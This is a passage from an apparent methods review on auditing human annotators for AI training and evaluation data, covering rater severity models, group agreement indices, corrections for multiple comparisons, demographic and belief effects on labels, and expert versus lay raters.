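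But labels from one rater tend to resemble each other. Suppose the intraclass correlation for raters is 0.10, meaning that a tenth of the variation in these yes-or-no choices lies between raters. The design effect, the same correction applied earlier to raters who work in clusters, is then 1 + (30 − 1) × 0.10 = 3.9. Each vendor's 1,200 labels therefore carry about as much information as 308 independent ones. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of 3.9, which lowers z to about 2.1. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 25 tries, and the plausible range for the true difference runs from just above zero to almost 16 points.

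More labels from the same people would hardly help.

| Raters per vendor | Labels per rater | Total labels per vendor | Equivalent independent labels | z for an eight-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 1,200 | 308 | 2.1 |
| 40 | 60 | 2,400 | 348 | 2.2 |
| 80 | 30 | 2,400 | 615 | 2.9 |

Doubling the number of labels each rater gives barely changes z, while doubling the number of raters raises it to 2.9 for the same total number of labels. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* reports a similar pattern in simulations. When the analysis tracked each rater's behavior across items, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 in one test on a chatbot safety dataset, and from 9 to 20 in another on a toxicity dataset.

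This example ignores the precision gained when both vendors label the same pairs. A shared pair with an unusually good long answer raises both vendors' percentages, so its effect mostly cancels out in the comparison. A mixed model accounts for this, so an audit with a good overlap set might find stronger evidence than a z of 2.1 suggests. The auditor should also estimate the intraclass correlation from the actual labels instead of assuming 0.10. The formula requires the correlation between the yes-or-no choices themselves, which is usually lower than the one calculated on the log-odds scale.

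Even a convincing result wouldn't explain why the vendors differ, and two vendors are too few to support a general claim about, say, vendors that pay by the task.

### Rasch models and hate speech ratings

When raters give scores on a scale, auditors often use a many-facet Rasch model. Researchers in education developed these models to deal with strict and lenient examiners. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, applied one to a collection of about 50,000 social media comments rated by about 10,000 people. Raters answered ten questions about each comment, such as whether it was insulting, dehumanizing or violent. The model is

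log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

Here P_k is the probability that a rater gives a particular response, such as "strongly agree," and P_(k−1) is the probability of the response just below it, such as "agree." A higher response always means more hateful. θ is the hatefulness of the comment, and δ is the difficulty of the question, which is high for the question about genocide because few comments call for genocide. α is the rater's severity, and τ_k is the extra step needed to reach response k. In this study, a severe rater is slow to call something hateful. Raising α by one unit divides the odds of the higher response by about 2.7.

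Because the model estimates all of these on one scale, a comment's score doesn't depend on whether strict or lenient people rated it. This works only if raters have comments in common, and in this collection 70 reference comments received more than 200 sets of ratings each. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (2022) notes that a developer can also feed the severity estimates into a classifier, which then predicts how a stricter or more lenient rater would label a comment.

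Differences in rater severity can also explain disagreements that look like carelessness. For *VetScore* (2026), students and practitioners rated how much harm veterinary claims could do, and their agreement was fairly low. In a Rasch model, individuals appeared to use the scale differently but consistently, and an auditor can correct for such consistent differences.

Strictness that depends on what an item is about, whether in one rater or a group, is more worrying than strictness about everything, which does not necessarily reflect bias against anyone. Psychometricians test for this dependence with methods related to differential item functioning, which occurs when groups that are alike on the quality being measured answer an item differently. Sachdeva and colleagues tested in three ways whether raters respond differently to comments about their own racial group.

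One audit fitted the model separately to comments targeting Black people and comments targeting white people, holding the question difficulties constant, to get two severity estimates for each of 4,276 people who had rated both kinds. The median difference for Black raters was 0.35, so their odds of choosing a more hateful rating were e^0.35, or 1.42, times as high when a comment targeted Black people. For white raters the odds ratio was 0.97, or almost no difference. Individuals in both groups varied widely.

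The second test kept all the comments together and gave each rater an adjustment for each target group. These adjustments correlated strongly with the differences from the first test (0.77). For most raters, though, the adjustment was not significantly different from zero. This method could help a developer find raters whose labels are worth checking, but it provides little information about someone who has rated only a few comments.

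For the third test, Sachdeva and colleagues replaced the individual adjustments with one for each pairing of rater group and target group, which made 64 adjustments for eight racial categories. White, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern raters were all significantly more likely to rate comments about their own group as hateful. Latinx raters were not, although there was plenty of data for them.

Sachdeva and colleagues call these differences "sensitivities" rather than "bias" because there is no trusted answer for how hateful a comment is. A Black rater may notice something in a comment that others miss. The raters also decided which group each comment targeted, and they agreed only moderately, so the sorting of comments by target group behind these results may also depend partly on the rater.

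*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that standard Rasch models usually assume a rater's severity stays the same from one subject to the next, regardless of the order in which the rater sees them. This is a weakness in long projects. Zhang and Esposito could check the assumption for their two reviewers, who had nine batches in common. The gap between the reviewers was not quite constant, ranging from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations, but it never changed direction.

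The gap also depended heavily on the question. The second reviewer was 1.40 standard deviations stricter on the agent's response delays, but only 0.13 stricter on the structure of the conversation. That reviewer also flagged fewer critical failures than the first. Subtracting a single number for strictness would have made some of these scores worse.

### Agreement within and across groups

An audit can also test whether members of a group agree with each other more than they agree with everyone else. Researchers often measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement is no better than chance.

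Alpha can be low even when raters usually agree. In the study of AI answers by Spiliopoulou and colleagues, all three raters gave the same score 81% of the time, but the average alpha was only 0.28 because most scores were high and much of the agreement was expected by chance. A high alpha can also be misleading. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine AI models answer the same ten questions about hate speech. Alpha was 0.76 on the violence question, but a Rasch analysis found that the five possible responses did not work as an ordered scale.

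Comparing the alphas of two groups doesn't reveal much either, because groups can have similar levels of internal agreement while giving different answers. In the 2022 hate speech study, Black and white raters had similar alphas, even though they differed in how they rated comments about their own groups.

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, address this by measuring agreement across groups as well. Their group association index is

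GAI = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

A value of 1 means that the grouping makes no difference. A value above 1 means that members agree with each other more than with outsiders. A value below 1 means the reverse, which suggests that the group contains people with quite different views.

One of their datasets contains 350 conversations with a chatbot, each judged for safety by the same 104 people in the United States. Agreement was 0.218 among white men and 0.173 between white men and everyone else, for a GAI of 1.26. White men agreed with one another largely because they labelled conversations safe nearly three times as often as unsafe. For Asian women, the two figures were 0.073 and 0.134, for a GAI of 0.54. Neither gender nor age showed a significant association on its own, so an audit that checked only gender and age separately would have missed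 both results.

Prabhakaran and colleagues used a permutation test to decide which values of the index were significant. They shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters, left each person's labels unchanged, and recalculated the index. Repeating this many times shows how large the index gets when group membership is unrelated to the labels. The method suits rater data because every shuffle preserves the habits of individual raters, so a few people with unusual tastes are less likely to be mistaken for a group difference.

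The GAI is a ratio, so it can be large even when agreement within a group is poor. In their second dataset, which covers offensive posts, raters over 50 from China and culturally related countries had a GAI of 2.2, among the highest in the study. Agreement within this group was only 0.137, but the GAI was high because the group's agreement with everyone else was even lower, at 0.061. The index also doesn't show which way a group leans or whether it is right, so for the two vendors it would supplement the regression. Prabhakaran and colleagues say more work is needed to separate valuable disagreement from disagreement caused by, for example, poor training.

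### Searching through many groups

Auditors often don't know in advance which group to examine, so they try many. If there are no real differences and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 independent tests is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. An audit can easily exceed 20 tests, since five ethnic categories, two genders and three age bands make 30 combinations, even without counting vendors or education.

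Statisticians commonly correct for running many tests in one of two ways. Holm's method limits the chance of even one false alarm. With 20 tests and a 5% limit, the smallest p-value must be below 5%/20, or 0.25%, the next smallest below 5%/19, and so on until one fails. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings.

The choice of correction can change the conclusion. In the hate speech study, four of the eight racial groups were significantly more sensitive to comments about themselves before correction, with p-values of 0.0001, 0.0007, 0.021 and 0.022. All four results remain significant after Benjamini-Hochberg across the eight tests, but only those for white and Black raters do after Holm. Zhang and Esposito applied both methods to nine aspects of their interviewing agent. Five improvements were significant before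 correction, four after Benjamini-Hochberg and one after Holm. Benjamini-Hochberg seems reasonable for deciding which groups to study next, but a developer that intends to drop a vendor should prefer Holm because it is stricter.

Correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't solve the problem of small groups. The chatbot safety dataset was designed for demographic comparisons, yet its 104 raters included only two white millennials. Prabhakaran and colleagues did not test combinations of age and ethnicity because some of the groups were too small to assess. Their result for white men remained significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, but it is based on only nine raters.

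Partial pooling is a compromise between trusting a small group's average and ignoring it. The estimate for each group is

w × group average + (1 − w) × overall average

where w is the variance between groups divided by the sum of that variance and the squared standard error of the group's average. Suppose that raters overall choose the longer answer 62% of the time, that the averages of different groups typically vary by about five points, and that each rater gives 30 labels with an intraclass correlation of 0.10, as before. If a group of four raters chooses the longer answer 80% of the time, w is about 0.25 and the estimate is 66%. If a group of 100 raters does the same, w is about 0.89 and the estimate is 78%.

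Mixed-effects models do this automatically when the auditor treats groups, like raters, as random draws. Maurer and colleagues used a stronger version because each of their datasets had between 455 and 1,652 possible effects. Their method shrinks small or uncertain effects almost to zero and changes large, clear ones little.

However, partial pooling can hide a real difference in a small group. If those four raters are the only ones who speak the dialect in a prompt, moving their estimate toward the overall average may discard the information the developer needs. An auditor should therefore report the number of raters and the group's unadjusted average alongside the pooled estimate. If the group matters, recruiting more raters from it is a better solution.

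### Checking the result on fresh labels

The last step is to repeat the test on labels not used in the original analysis. For the two vendors, the auditor should draw new raters from each, give them a new random set of shared items, and run the same model without changing the hypothesis. Holding back some of the existing labels is cheaper, but the auditor should then hold back all the labels from some raters. If the same people appear in both sets, their personal habits will replicate too and could be mistaken for a difference between vendors.

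Maurer and colleagues tried this with a dataset in which 4,309 people from around the world had rated online comments for toxicity. They divided the raters at random into two halves with similar backgrounds and analyzed each half separately. Although the items and instructions were the same and their method had already filtered out weak effects, only about half of the effects they found appeared in both halves. For instance, Egyptian raters seemed to respond differently to abusive words in one half but not in the other.

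They then ran a harder test that compared three samples from another dataset, each with different raters and different comments. Only two rater characteristics had an effect in all three samples: whether the rater was fine with seeing the particular comment, and whether the rater thought it should be removed. Both are opinions about the comment, so a record of the rater's background would not have contained them.

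## How much do demographics and beliefs explain?

Raters who disagree about whether a post is offensive may differ more in what they believe than in their age or race. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) measured both. In its first study, 641 people in the United States rated 15 social media posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts expressed anti-Black views, five used African American English and five contained swearwords. Participants then filled in questionnaires about their attitudes, including a scale for racist beliefs that covers denial of racial inequality and resentment of racial minorities.

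For the anti-Black posts, beliefs predicted offensiveness ratings far better than race or gender did.

| Rater's trait | Offensiveness ratings | Rough share of the differences between raters |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | Lower (r = −0.51) | 26% |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | Higher (r = 0.45) | 20% |
| Conservative politics | Lower (r = −0.37) | 14% |
| Being a woman, compared with a man | Higher (d = 0.32) | 2% |
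| Being Black, compared with white | Higher (d = 0.30) | 1% |

r is a correlation, and d is the gap between two groups' averages in standard deviations. The last column is r squared, with d first converted to r in the bottom two rows. The shares can't be added up because they overlap, as some attitudes go together with politics or race.

The 26% is a share of the differences between people's average ratings over five posts, which are only part of the variation in individual labels. In the sexism labels that Mohammadi and colleagues analyzed, raters accounted for only 13% of the variation in individual labels, so a belief that explained 26% of the differences between raters would explain about 3% of the variation in labels. The racism questionnaire also nearly repeats the rating task, since someone who denies that racial inequality exists is unlikely to object to a post asking why there is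 no white history month.

More conservative raters were less likely to find anti-Black posts toxic, but more likely to find posts in African American English toxic.

Sap and colleagues' second study was closer to an ordinary labelling project, with 173 people rating 571 posts and six raters per post. The analysis included a statistical term for each rater. Raters with stronger racist beliefs still gave anti-Black posts lower scores, but politics, gender and race no longer had a clear effect on the ratings of those posts.

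### What the larger datasets show

Researchers have since built several datasets to study who disagrees with whom. Four of them appear repeatedly in this literature.

| Dataset | People | What they judged |
|---|---|---|
| POPQUORN, offensiveness part | 262 in the US | 1,500 Reddit comments |
| DICES-350 | 104 in the US | Safety of 350 chatbot conversations |
| D3CODE | About 4,300 in many countries | Toxicity of about 4,400 online comments |
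| PRISM | More than 1,500 worldwide | Chatbot answers in their own conversations |

*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) introduced POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 labels for four tasks from samples that match the US population by sex, age and race. On a five-point scale, Black raters scored the same comment 0.29 points more offensive than white raters did. People aged 60 to 64 scored it 0.31 points higher than those aged 18 to 25, while men and women did not differ significantly. For a time this was some of the best evidence that background matters, but these group effects disappeared when Maurer and colleagues added a rater term.

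POPQUORN also includes a reading test, in which 459 people answered about ten questions each. Pei and Jurgens scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the official answer. People with graduate degrees scored 0.06 higher than those who had finished only high school, and Hispanic raters scored 0.15 lower than Asian raters. Pei and Jurgens note that such gaps mirror unequal access to education in the US. The model behind these figures has no rater term either. In eight of 50 mismatches that the researchers checked by hand, the raters were right and the official answer was wrong.

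In DICES, the chatbot safety dataset, white men agreed with one another unusually often. Maurer and colleagues split D3CODE, the international dataset, into two halves with different raters. The only rater trait that had an effect by itself in both halves was a moral value, the importance the rater gave to protecting vulnerable people from harm.

PRISM participants reported nine personal characteristics and scored, from 0 to 100, how much they cared about qualities such as creativity, factuality and safety in a chatbot. *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) found that these scores varied somewhat with all nine characteristics, and most with religion, location and ethnicity. For example, Black and African participants tended to give more weight to creativity, diversity and personalization. Tests on the answers participants chose also showed group differences.

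In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculated how much of the disagreement about the same item any single demographic trait explains. The maximum was 6.2% in D3CODE, 2.6% in POPQUORN and 1.7% in DICES. Pairs of raters agreed 63% to 71% of the time, depending on the dataset, and sharing a demographic group raised agreement by at most 3.1 percentage points.

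### Why a large gap can explain little

Even when demographics explain this little of the variation, the gap between groups can be large enough to matter to a developer. Suppose two groups of equal size rate a comment, and 62.5% of one group mark it offensive while 37.5% of the other do. The groups would reach opposite majority verdicts, yet group membership explains only 0.25², or about 6%, of the variation in labels, because raters within each group disagree nearly as much as raters overall.

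The same arithmetic helps explain a puzzling result. Mohammadi and colleagues studied sexism labels that about 650 people in 45 countries gave to English and Spanish tweets. About 79% of the variation in labels lay between tweets, yet some of the odds ratios for raters' backgrounds were far from 1. Raters in Africa had 0.06 times the odds of raters in Europe of calling the same tweet sexist. Compared with white raters, Latino raters had 0.46 times the odds and Black raters had 5.50 times the odds, although the estimate for Black raters was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

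An odds ratio compares two people judging the same tweet, and its effect on the probability depends on the tweet. If a European rater has a 50% chance of calling a borderline tweet sexist, an odds ratio of 0.06 means that an otherwise similar rater in Africa has about a 5% chance. But the tweets in this model vary so much that many are not borderline. For a tweet one standard deviation above the middle, the same odds ratio lowers the chance from 99.7% to 95%. Averaged over the model's whole range of tweets and raters, the chance drops from roughly 48% to 31%.

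The variance a trait explains also depends on how many raters have it. A yes-or-no trait with coefficient β, held by a fraction p of the raters, adds p(1 − p)β² to the variance. The largest effect in the study is for raters in Africa, with a coefficient of −2.87. If they gave 10% of the labels, the trait would add 0.1 × 0.9 × 2.87², or 0.74, to a total variance of about 43, which is less than 2%.

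The odds ratios are still not reliable, because race and region overlap and their effects are hard to separate. For a Black rater living in Africa, both ratios apply, and the combined odds ratio is about 0.3 (5.50 × 0.06), much less extreme than 0.06. Language may also have an effect, since only 24% of the people who labelled English tweets lived in English-speaking countries.

### Predicting a label from a profile

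If background explains labels, a model should predict a rater's labels better when given that rater's background. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this on 147,297 labels from 2,614 people in five datasets, including DICES and two parts of POPQUORN. They trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict each person's label. One version received only the text. Others also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an arbitrary identification number, or both.

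For new texts labeled by raters in the training data, giving the model a rater's demographic profile improved its predictions slightly, and giving it the rater's identification number improved them much more. Using both was hardly better than using the number alone. The profile barely helped predict labels from raters who were not in the training data.

Orlikowski and colleagues found that the slight improvement was concentrated among raters whose combination of traits was unique in the dataset, with no consistent gain for raters with common profiles. If only one rater is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, her profile identifies her just as an ID number would, and the model can learn her personal rating habits from it.

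Orlikowski and others had reached a similar conclusion in a 2023 paper using one trait at a time, and had warned of the ecological fallacy, which means inferring a person's views from the average of a group. Zhang and Çöltekin dispute that conclusion in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026), arguing that single traits are too crude and that the 2023 design gave the model too few labels per rater to learn from. They used seven or eight traits together to predict individual labels in two datasets. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of toxic labels a model finds with the share of its toxic predictions that are right.

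| Information given to the model | Hate speech | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, trained on majority labels | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Text, with a separate output for each rater | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Text and the rater's full profile, best method | 0.73 | 0.65 |

The improvement is large, but it doesn't show that the model learned anything about groups. Zhang and Çöltekin put different texts in the training and test sets, but nearly all the hate speech raters appeared in both. Seven traits with four values each allow 16,384 profiles, and the hate speech dataset has about 2,300 raters, so many raters probably have a unique profile. The text-only model was also at a disadvantage, because it was trained on majority labels but tested on individual ones. Testing the full profiles on unseen raters would be a much better way to settle the dispute.

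A rater's past behavior seems more informative than a profile. Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*, used a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and commenters decide who was at fault. Their model predicted commenters' verdicts with an F1 score of 56.0 out of 100 when it had no information about the commenter. Adding comments in which the person had revealed demographic details raised the score to 58.6, more than comments about attitudes, experiences or relationships did. But five of the person's past comments chosen at random did almost as well, at 58.1, and the five most similar to the new conflict raised it to 62.6. The commenters were volunteers on a public forum, but for paid raters the equivalent record is their earlier labels.

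Predicting individuals may be too demanding a test for a developer who cares about averages. Wang and colleagues split each label into three parts:

label = typical judgment of the item + group's deviation + individual remainder

Demographics can't predict how an individual rater deviates from their group. But averaging labels from n raters in a group can reveal a group deviation too small to see in one label. If the individual deviations are independent, averaging divides their variance by n and leaves the group's deviation intact. For a comment that splits raters evenly, the variance is 0.25 for one label and 0.01 for an average of 25 labels.

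Wang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they told language models about each rater's background and asked them to reason about it, the F1 score for predicting individual labels rose only from 0.41 to 0.43. The average squared error in predicting what share of all raters would find an item offensive fell from 0.19 to 0.13. Some of that gain may come simply from making less extreme predictions. A model that doesn't know who is rating tends to predict the same label for everyone, so its predicted share is close to 0% or 100%. Varying the profiles produces more moderate shares. On the simpler task of predicting a yes-or-no verdict for the whole population, balanced accuracy rose only from 67% to 69%.

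### When background matters more

A trait can have a small average effect because it matters only in combination with another trait, or only for certain items. Maurer and colleagues looked for both patterns in four datasets of harmful language.

Maurer and colleagues analyzed 3,556 comments and 1,385 raters from the hate speech collection that Sachdeva and colleagues studied. No single trait had a clear effect, but age and political ideology did in combination. Older people gave lower hate speech ratings than younger people among the more conservative raters, but higher ratings among the more liberal ones. In D3CODE, the combinations that mattered included age with economic status among Egyptian raters, and economic status with belief in equality among Chinese raters.

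Background also seems to matter more when the content concerns the rater's own group. Sachdeva and colleagues found this for several racial groups, and Maurer and colleagues found a hint of it for gender in D3CODE, where women appeared to give higher toxicity ratings to comments containing slurs related to prostitution. If women and men differ mainly on such comments, a test on a general sample could easily miss the difference, and POPQUORN's test may have missed it for this reason. Maurer and colleagues suggest having many women of different backgrounds label items with slurs aimed at women.

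Particular words can divide raters even when the content isn't about the raters. In POPQUORN, the number of hateful words in a comment made little difference to the youngest raters' scores but a larger difference as raters' age increased. Older and younger raters might therefore agree about a politely worded insult but disagree about one full of slurs. Roughly 40% of the effects that Maurer and colleagues found in D3CODE were combinations of a rater trait and a type of word.

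Raters' personal experiences can matter too. In a dataset of comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan, one recurring effect involved both the rater's view of technology and whether they had ever been a target of toxic comments. Standard demographic forms don't cover either.

These findings are more specific than the older claims about whole groups but also easier to get wrong, and about half of those in D3CODE did not replicate. All four datasets are in English and concern harmful language, so the results may not apply to judgments of helpfulness or accuracy. An auditor could reasonably use the findings to choose a hypothesis to test, such as a gender gap on sexist slurs.

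### Do group differences reach the trained model?

A difference between groups of raters affects users only if it carries over into the trained model. Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Whose Preferences?* by showing raters two similar, often toxic comments about different groups, such as Catholics and women, and asking whether it would be unfair to delete one and keep the other. The 1,000 raters each judged 20 of 1,500 pairs, which were chosen because earlier raters had disagreed about them.

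The odds of accepting different treatment were 0.79 times as high for raters who had finished only high school as for those with a bachelor's degree, and 0.85 times as high for raters aged 38 or over as for younger raters. Race and gender had no significant effect. The analysis had no term for individual raters, so these results are probably less certain than they look. The age gap reversed when Lerner and colleagues asked what the average American would think, with an odds ratio of 1.27. An auditor who didn't know which question the raters had answered could draw the wrong conclusion about older people.

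Lerner and colleagues then trained separate classifiers on labels from different groups. The classifiers behaved differently, so some of the differences between the groups' labels did carry over. But a classifier trained on one group's labels was usually not the best at predicting that group's labels. All the classifiers did better on certain groups, such as raters aged 38 or over. Some groups' labels may be more predictable. If so, poor accuracy for a group doesn't prove that the training data left it out.

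The most direct evidence on chatbots comes from a 2026 conference paper by Ali, Zhao and colleagues, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate chatbot answers to prompts about gender. Each person rated five answers on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. Men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did.

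These percentages probably refer to odds. If half of women would rate an answer above a given point on the toxicity scale, 18% lower odds for men would mean that about 45% of men would do the same.

Ali and colleagues trained seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Models trained on women's toxicity ratings were about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than models trained on men's. Training on liberals' rather than conservatives' ratings, or on white rather than Black participants' ratings, raised emotional awareness scores by nearly five points. The models picked up group differences only on the quality they were trained for. For instance, training on women's toxicity ratings had no significant effect on emotional awareness.

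A language model, GPT-4o-mini, graded all these outputs. Its grades matched those of human experts 85% of the time, but they may fit some groups' idea of emotional awareness better than others'. The scores therefore don't show that one group's ratings are better training data. Other choices by the developer mattered more than the raters' demographics. Keeping every individual rating reduced toxicity by 24 points, while majority voting reduced it by 16, and this gap was larger than any between demographic groups.

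Most developers don't train a separate model for each group, so it also matters how well ordinary models match different people. Sap and colleagues tested Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector. On anti-Black posts, its scores were closer to the ratings of people with stronger racist beliefs. Li and colleagues ran a broader test, measuring how often each of nine public reward models preferred the same answer as the PRISM participants. They then calculated the gap in agreement between the best-matched and worst-matched groups.

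| Participants grouped by | Gap in agreement, lowest to highest of nine models |
|---|---|
| Gender | 0.8 to 5.6 points |
| Location | 2.7 to 8.1 points |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 to 8.4 points |
| Religion | 7.8 to 16.1 points |

The wide gaps between religious groups call for some caution. The gap between the highest and lowest groups tends to be larger by chance when there are many groups and some are small. The significance tests also treated every comparison as independent, although many came from the same person. Finally, PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so a model might match one group better because that group asked easier questions.

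Li and colleagues suggest that the companies building these models drew their raters unevenly from around the world. That is plausible, and two reward models that shared a base model but used different preference data had noticeably different gaps (8.1 and 5.1 points for location). But the PRISM participants did not provide the labels used to train these models, and without provenance for the raters who did, nobody can trace a gap to its source.

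More worryingly, raters' wider opinions could pass into a model through labels on unrelated subjects. A small experiment tested this using PRISM conversations that had not been steered toward values or controversy. It trained versions of a small language model on about 600 preference pairs from each of four countries: the US, the UK, Chile and Mexico. Each version then answered international survey questions on social and political topics.

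None of the four versions matched its own country's opinions reliably better than those of the other countries. All were closer to American and British opinion than to Chilean or Mexican opinion, probably because of what the base model had already learned. The American and British versions differed slightly in style, such as in how often they used colons and question marks, but a classifier could tell their writing apart only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The experiment used so little data and such a small model (half a billion parameters) that it could have missed a weak effect. It also can't rule one out in a commercial model trained on far more labels.

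## Do experts give better labels?

A rater's expertise can mean a credential such as a pharmacy degree, accuracy on gold items, or practice with a particular project's instructions. A pharmacist on the first day of a labelling job has the credential but no practice. Someone who has rated medical answers for two years may have plenty of practice and a good score on gold items, but no medical training.

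Recent studies mostly examine one of these at a time, so they don't give a clear ranking. They suggest that trained raters notice things that lay raters miss, but that credentialed experts can still disagree with each other, even psychiatrists judging replies about suicide.

### Experts and lay raters on the same answers

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) collected Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice, and had GPT-5.6 reply to them. Two clinically trained raters from a university counseling program each judged 60 of the replies. 94 US adults judged the same 60 and 30 others, with about three people per reply. Both groups looked for particular behaviors, such as soothing the user or endorsing the user's view of events.

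A majority of lay raters saw endorsement in only 18 of the 30 instances (60%) where both experts saw it. Lay raters also found replies written in the style of a friend about as helpful as those in the style of a therapist, although the friend-style replies endorsed the user's view more often. A developer who collected only lay preferences would probably not notice this difference in endorsement.

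However, the experts were an imperfect standard. They agreed well about soothing but only moderately about endorsement, and the 60% covers only the instances on which they agreed. There were so few of these that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%.

Experts and lay raters can also have opposite preferences. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) asked 28 graduates of leading US creative writing programs and 516 other college-educated readers to compare pairs of short passages imitating famous authors. Each pair had one passage by a person and one by an AI model, and readers didn't know which was which. When the models worked from ordinary prompts, the reported odds ratios imply that the writing graduates chose the AI passage as better written about 27% of the time, and the general readers about 57% of the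 time.

After the researchers trained a model on each author's complete works, the graduates chose its passages 58% of the time and the general readers 70%, so the graduates were not simply hostile to AI. But the graduates had written the human passages. None judged their own, but they may have favored a style they had all learned in similar programs.

| Judgment | Experts | Lay raters | Agreement among experts | Agreement among lay raters |
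|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the reply soothe the user? (Chi and colleagues) | 2 | 94 | 0.80 | About 0.3 |
| Does the reply endorse the user's view? (Chi and colleagues) | 2 | 94 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Which prompted passage is better written? (Chakrabarty and colleagues) | 28 | 516 | 0.41 | 0.08 |

The agreement figures use more than one statistic, but on each, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is roughly chance. On every question, experts agreed with one another much more than lay raters did. That makes their labels less noisy, but people who trained in similar places can share a bias.

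### When experts disagree

In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers from chatbots, physicians decide whether an answer meets a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians. Most cases had two physicians, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two people answering at random at that rate would disagree on 2 × 0.77 × 0.23, or 35%, of cases. The physicians agreed more often than they would have by chance, but not overwhelmingly so.

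Very little of the disagreement comes from individual physicians being strict or lenient. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4% of the variation in labels, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion accounted for another 15.8%, leaving 81.8% unexplained. Borgohain and Mariathas's model has no term for the individual case, so the unexplained variation includes real differences between good and bad answers, although they describe it as noise in physicians' judgments of particular cases.

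Missing information seems to affect disagreement more than who the physician is. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which the user's question was ambiguous or lacked context, but on only 13.4% of cases in which the medicine was uncertain, about the same as the 13.2% for cases with no uncertainty. Giving physicians fuller cases might therefore reduce disagreement more than hiring better-qualified physicians would, though most of the disagreement would remain.

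Agreement also depends on the task. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) reports that physicians scoring answers agreed 67% of the time on one set of diagnostic cases, but 95% of the time on a set about managing patients.

Psychiatrists did much worse in a study of replies to people in distress. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 AI replies on eight qualities, using five-point scales. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practicing together and discussing their differences. Even so, the intraclass correlation, here the share of variation in ratings that reflects differences between replies, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies on suicide than about replies on ADHD.

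Agreement was lowest on whether a reply made the chatbot's limits clear. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, including 163 of the 170 that another psychiatrist scored 4. In interviews, the first psychiatrist said they gave a high score only if the reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The second was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Averaging their scores of 2 and 4 gives a 3, which matches neither standard.

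Jafari and colleagues conclude that better measurement can't resolve such conflicts, because both positions are clinically defensible. That seems right if the developer wants to know what good care is. But if it only wants raters to apply its own policy, a one-line rule about disclaimers would probably remove much of the gap.

### What practice and gold items add

Mental health experts agreed much more in another study, which gave them more detailed instructions. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, trained six clinicians to rate 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, some of whom were at risk of suicide. The clinicians filled in a 30-item form with specific questions, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts when it needed to. They received feedback after every 30 conversations. Their Krippendorff's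 alpha was 0.77, compared with 0.15 for the three psychiatrists across all eight qualities.

The conversations and rating scales differed along with the instructions, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the instructions. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test, so they may have shared a view of good care before they started. Still, both groups had strong credentials, so credentials alone can't explain why one group agreed so much more.

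Clear instructions can sometimes make up for a lack of formal training. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), experienced annotators without medical training did two medical labelling tasks, because the guidelines specified which explicit patterns to find in the text. At least four of the five annotators agreed on 80% of items in one task and 61% in the other. Practice helps less when the instructions are vague. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), linguistics students spent a semester learning to mark evaluative language, with homework and group discussions, but their agreement was still too low for training a reliable classifier. The guidelines did not make clear whether to mark implicit evaluations.

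Agreement doesn't establish accuracy, so developers also test raters on gold items. Spiliopoulou and colleagues reported that their trained in-house raters averaged 91%, with at least 84% on each of six qualities. This seems to show that trained raters can match a more expert team.

The scoring was generous, though. Three experts rated each gold item, and an in-house rating counted as accurate if it fell anywhere between the experts' lowest and highest ratings. If the experts rated an answer 3, 4 and 5, any rating from 3 to 5 was accurate. Most answers also got high ratings from everyone, so a rater who always gave high ratings could score well.

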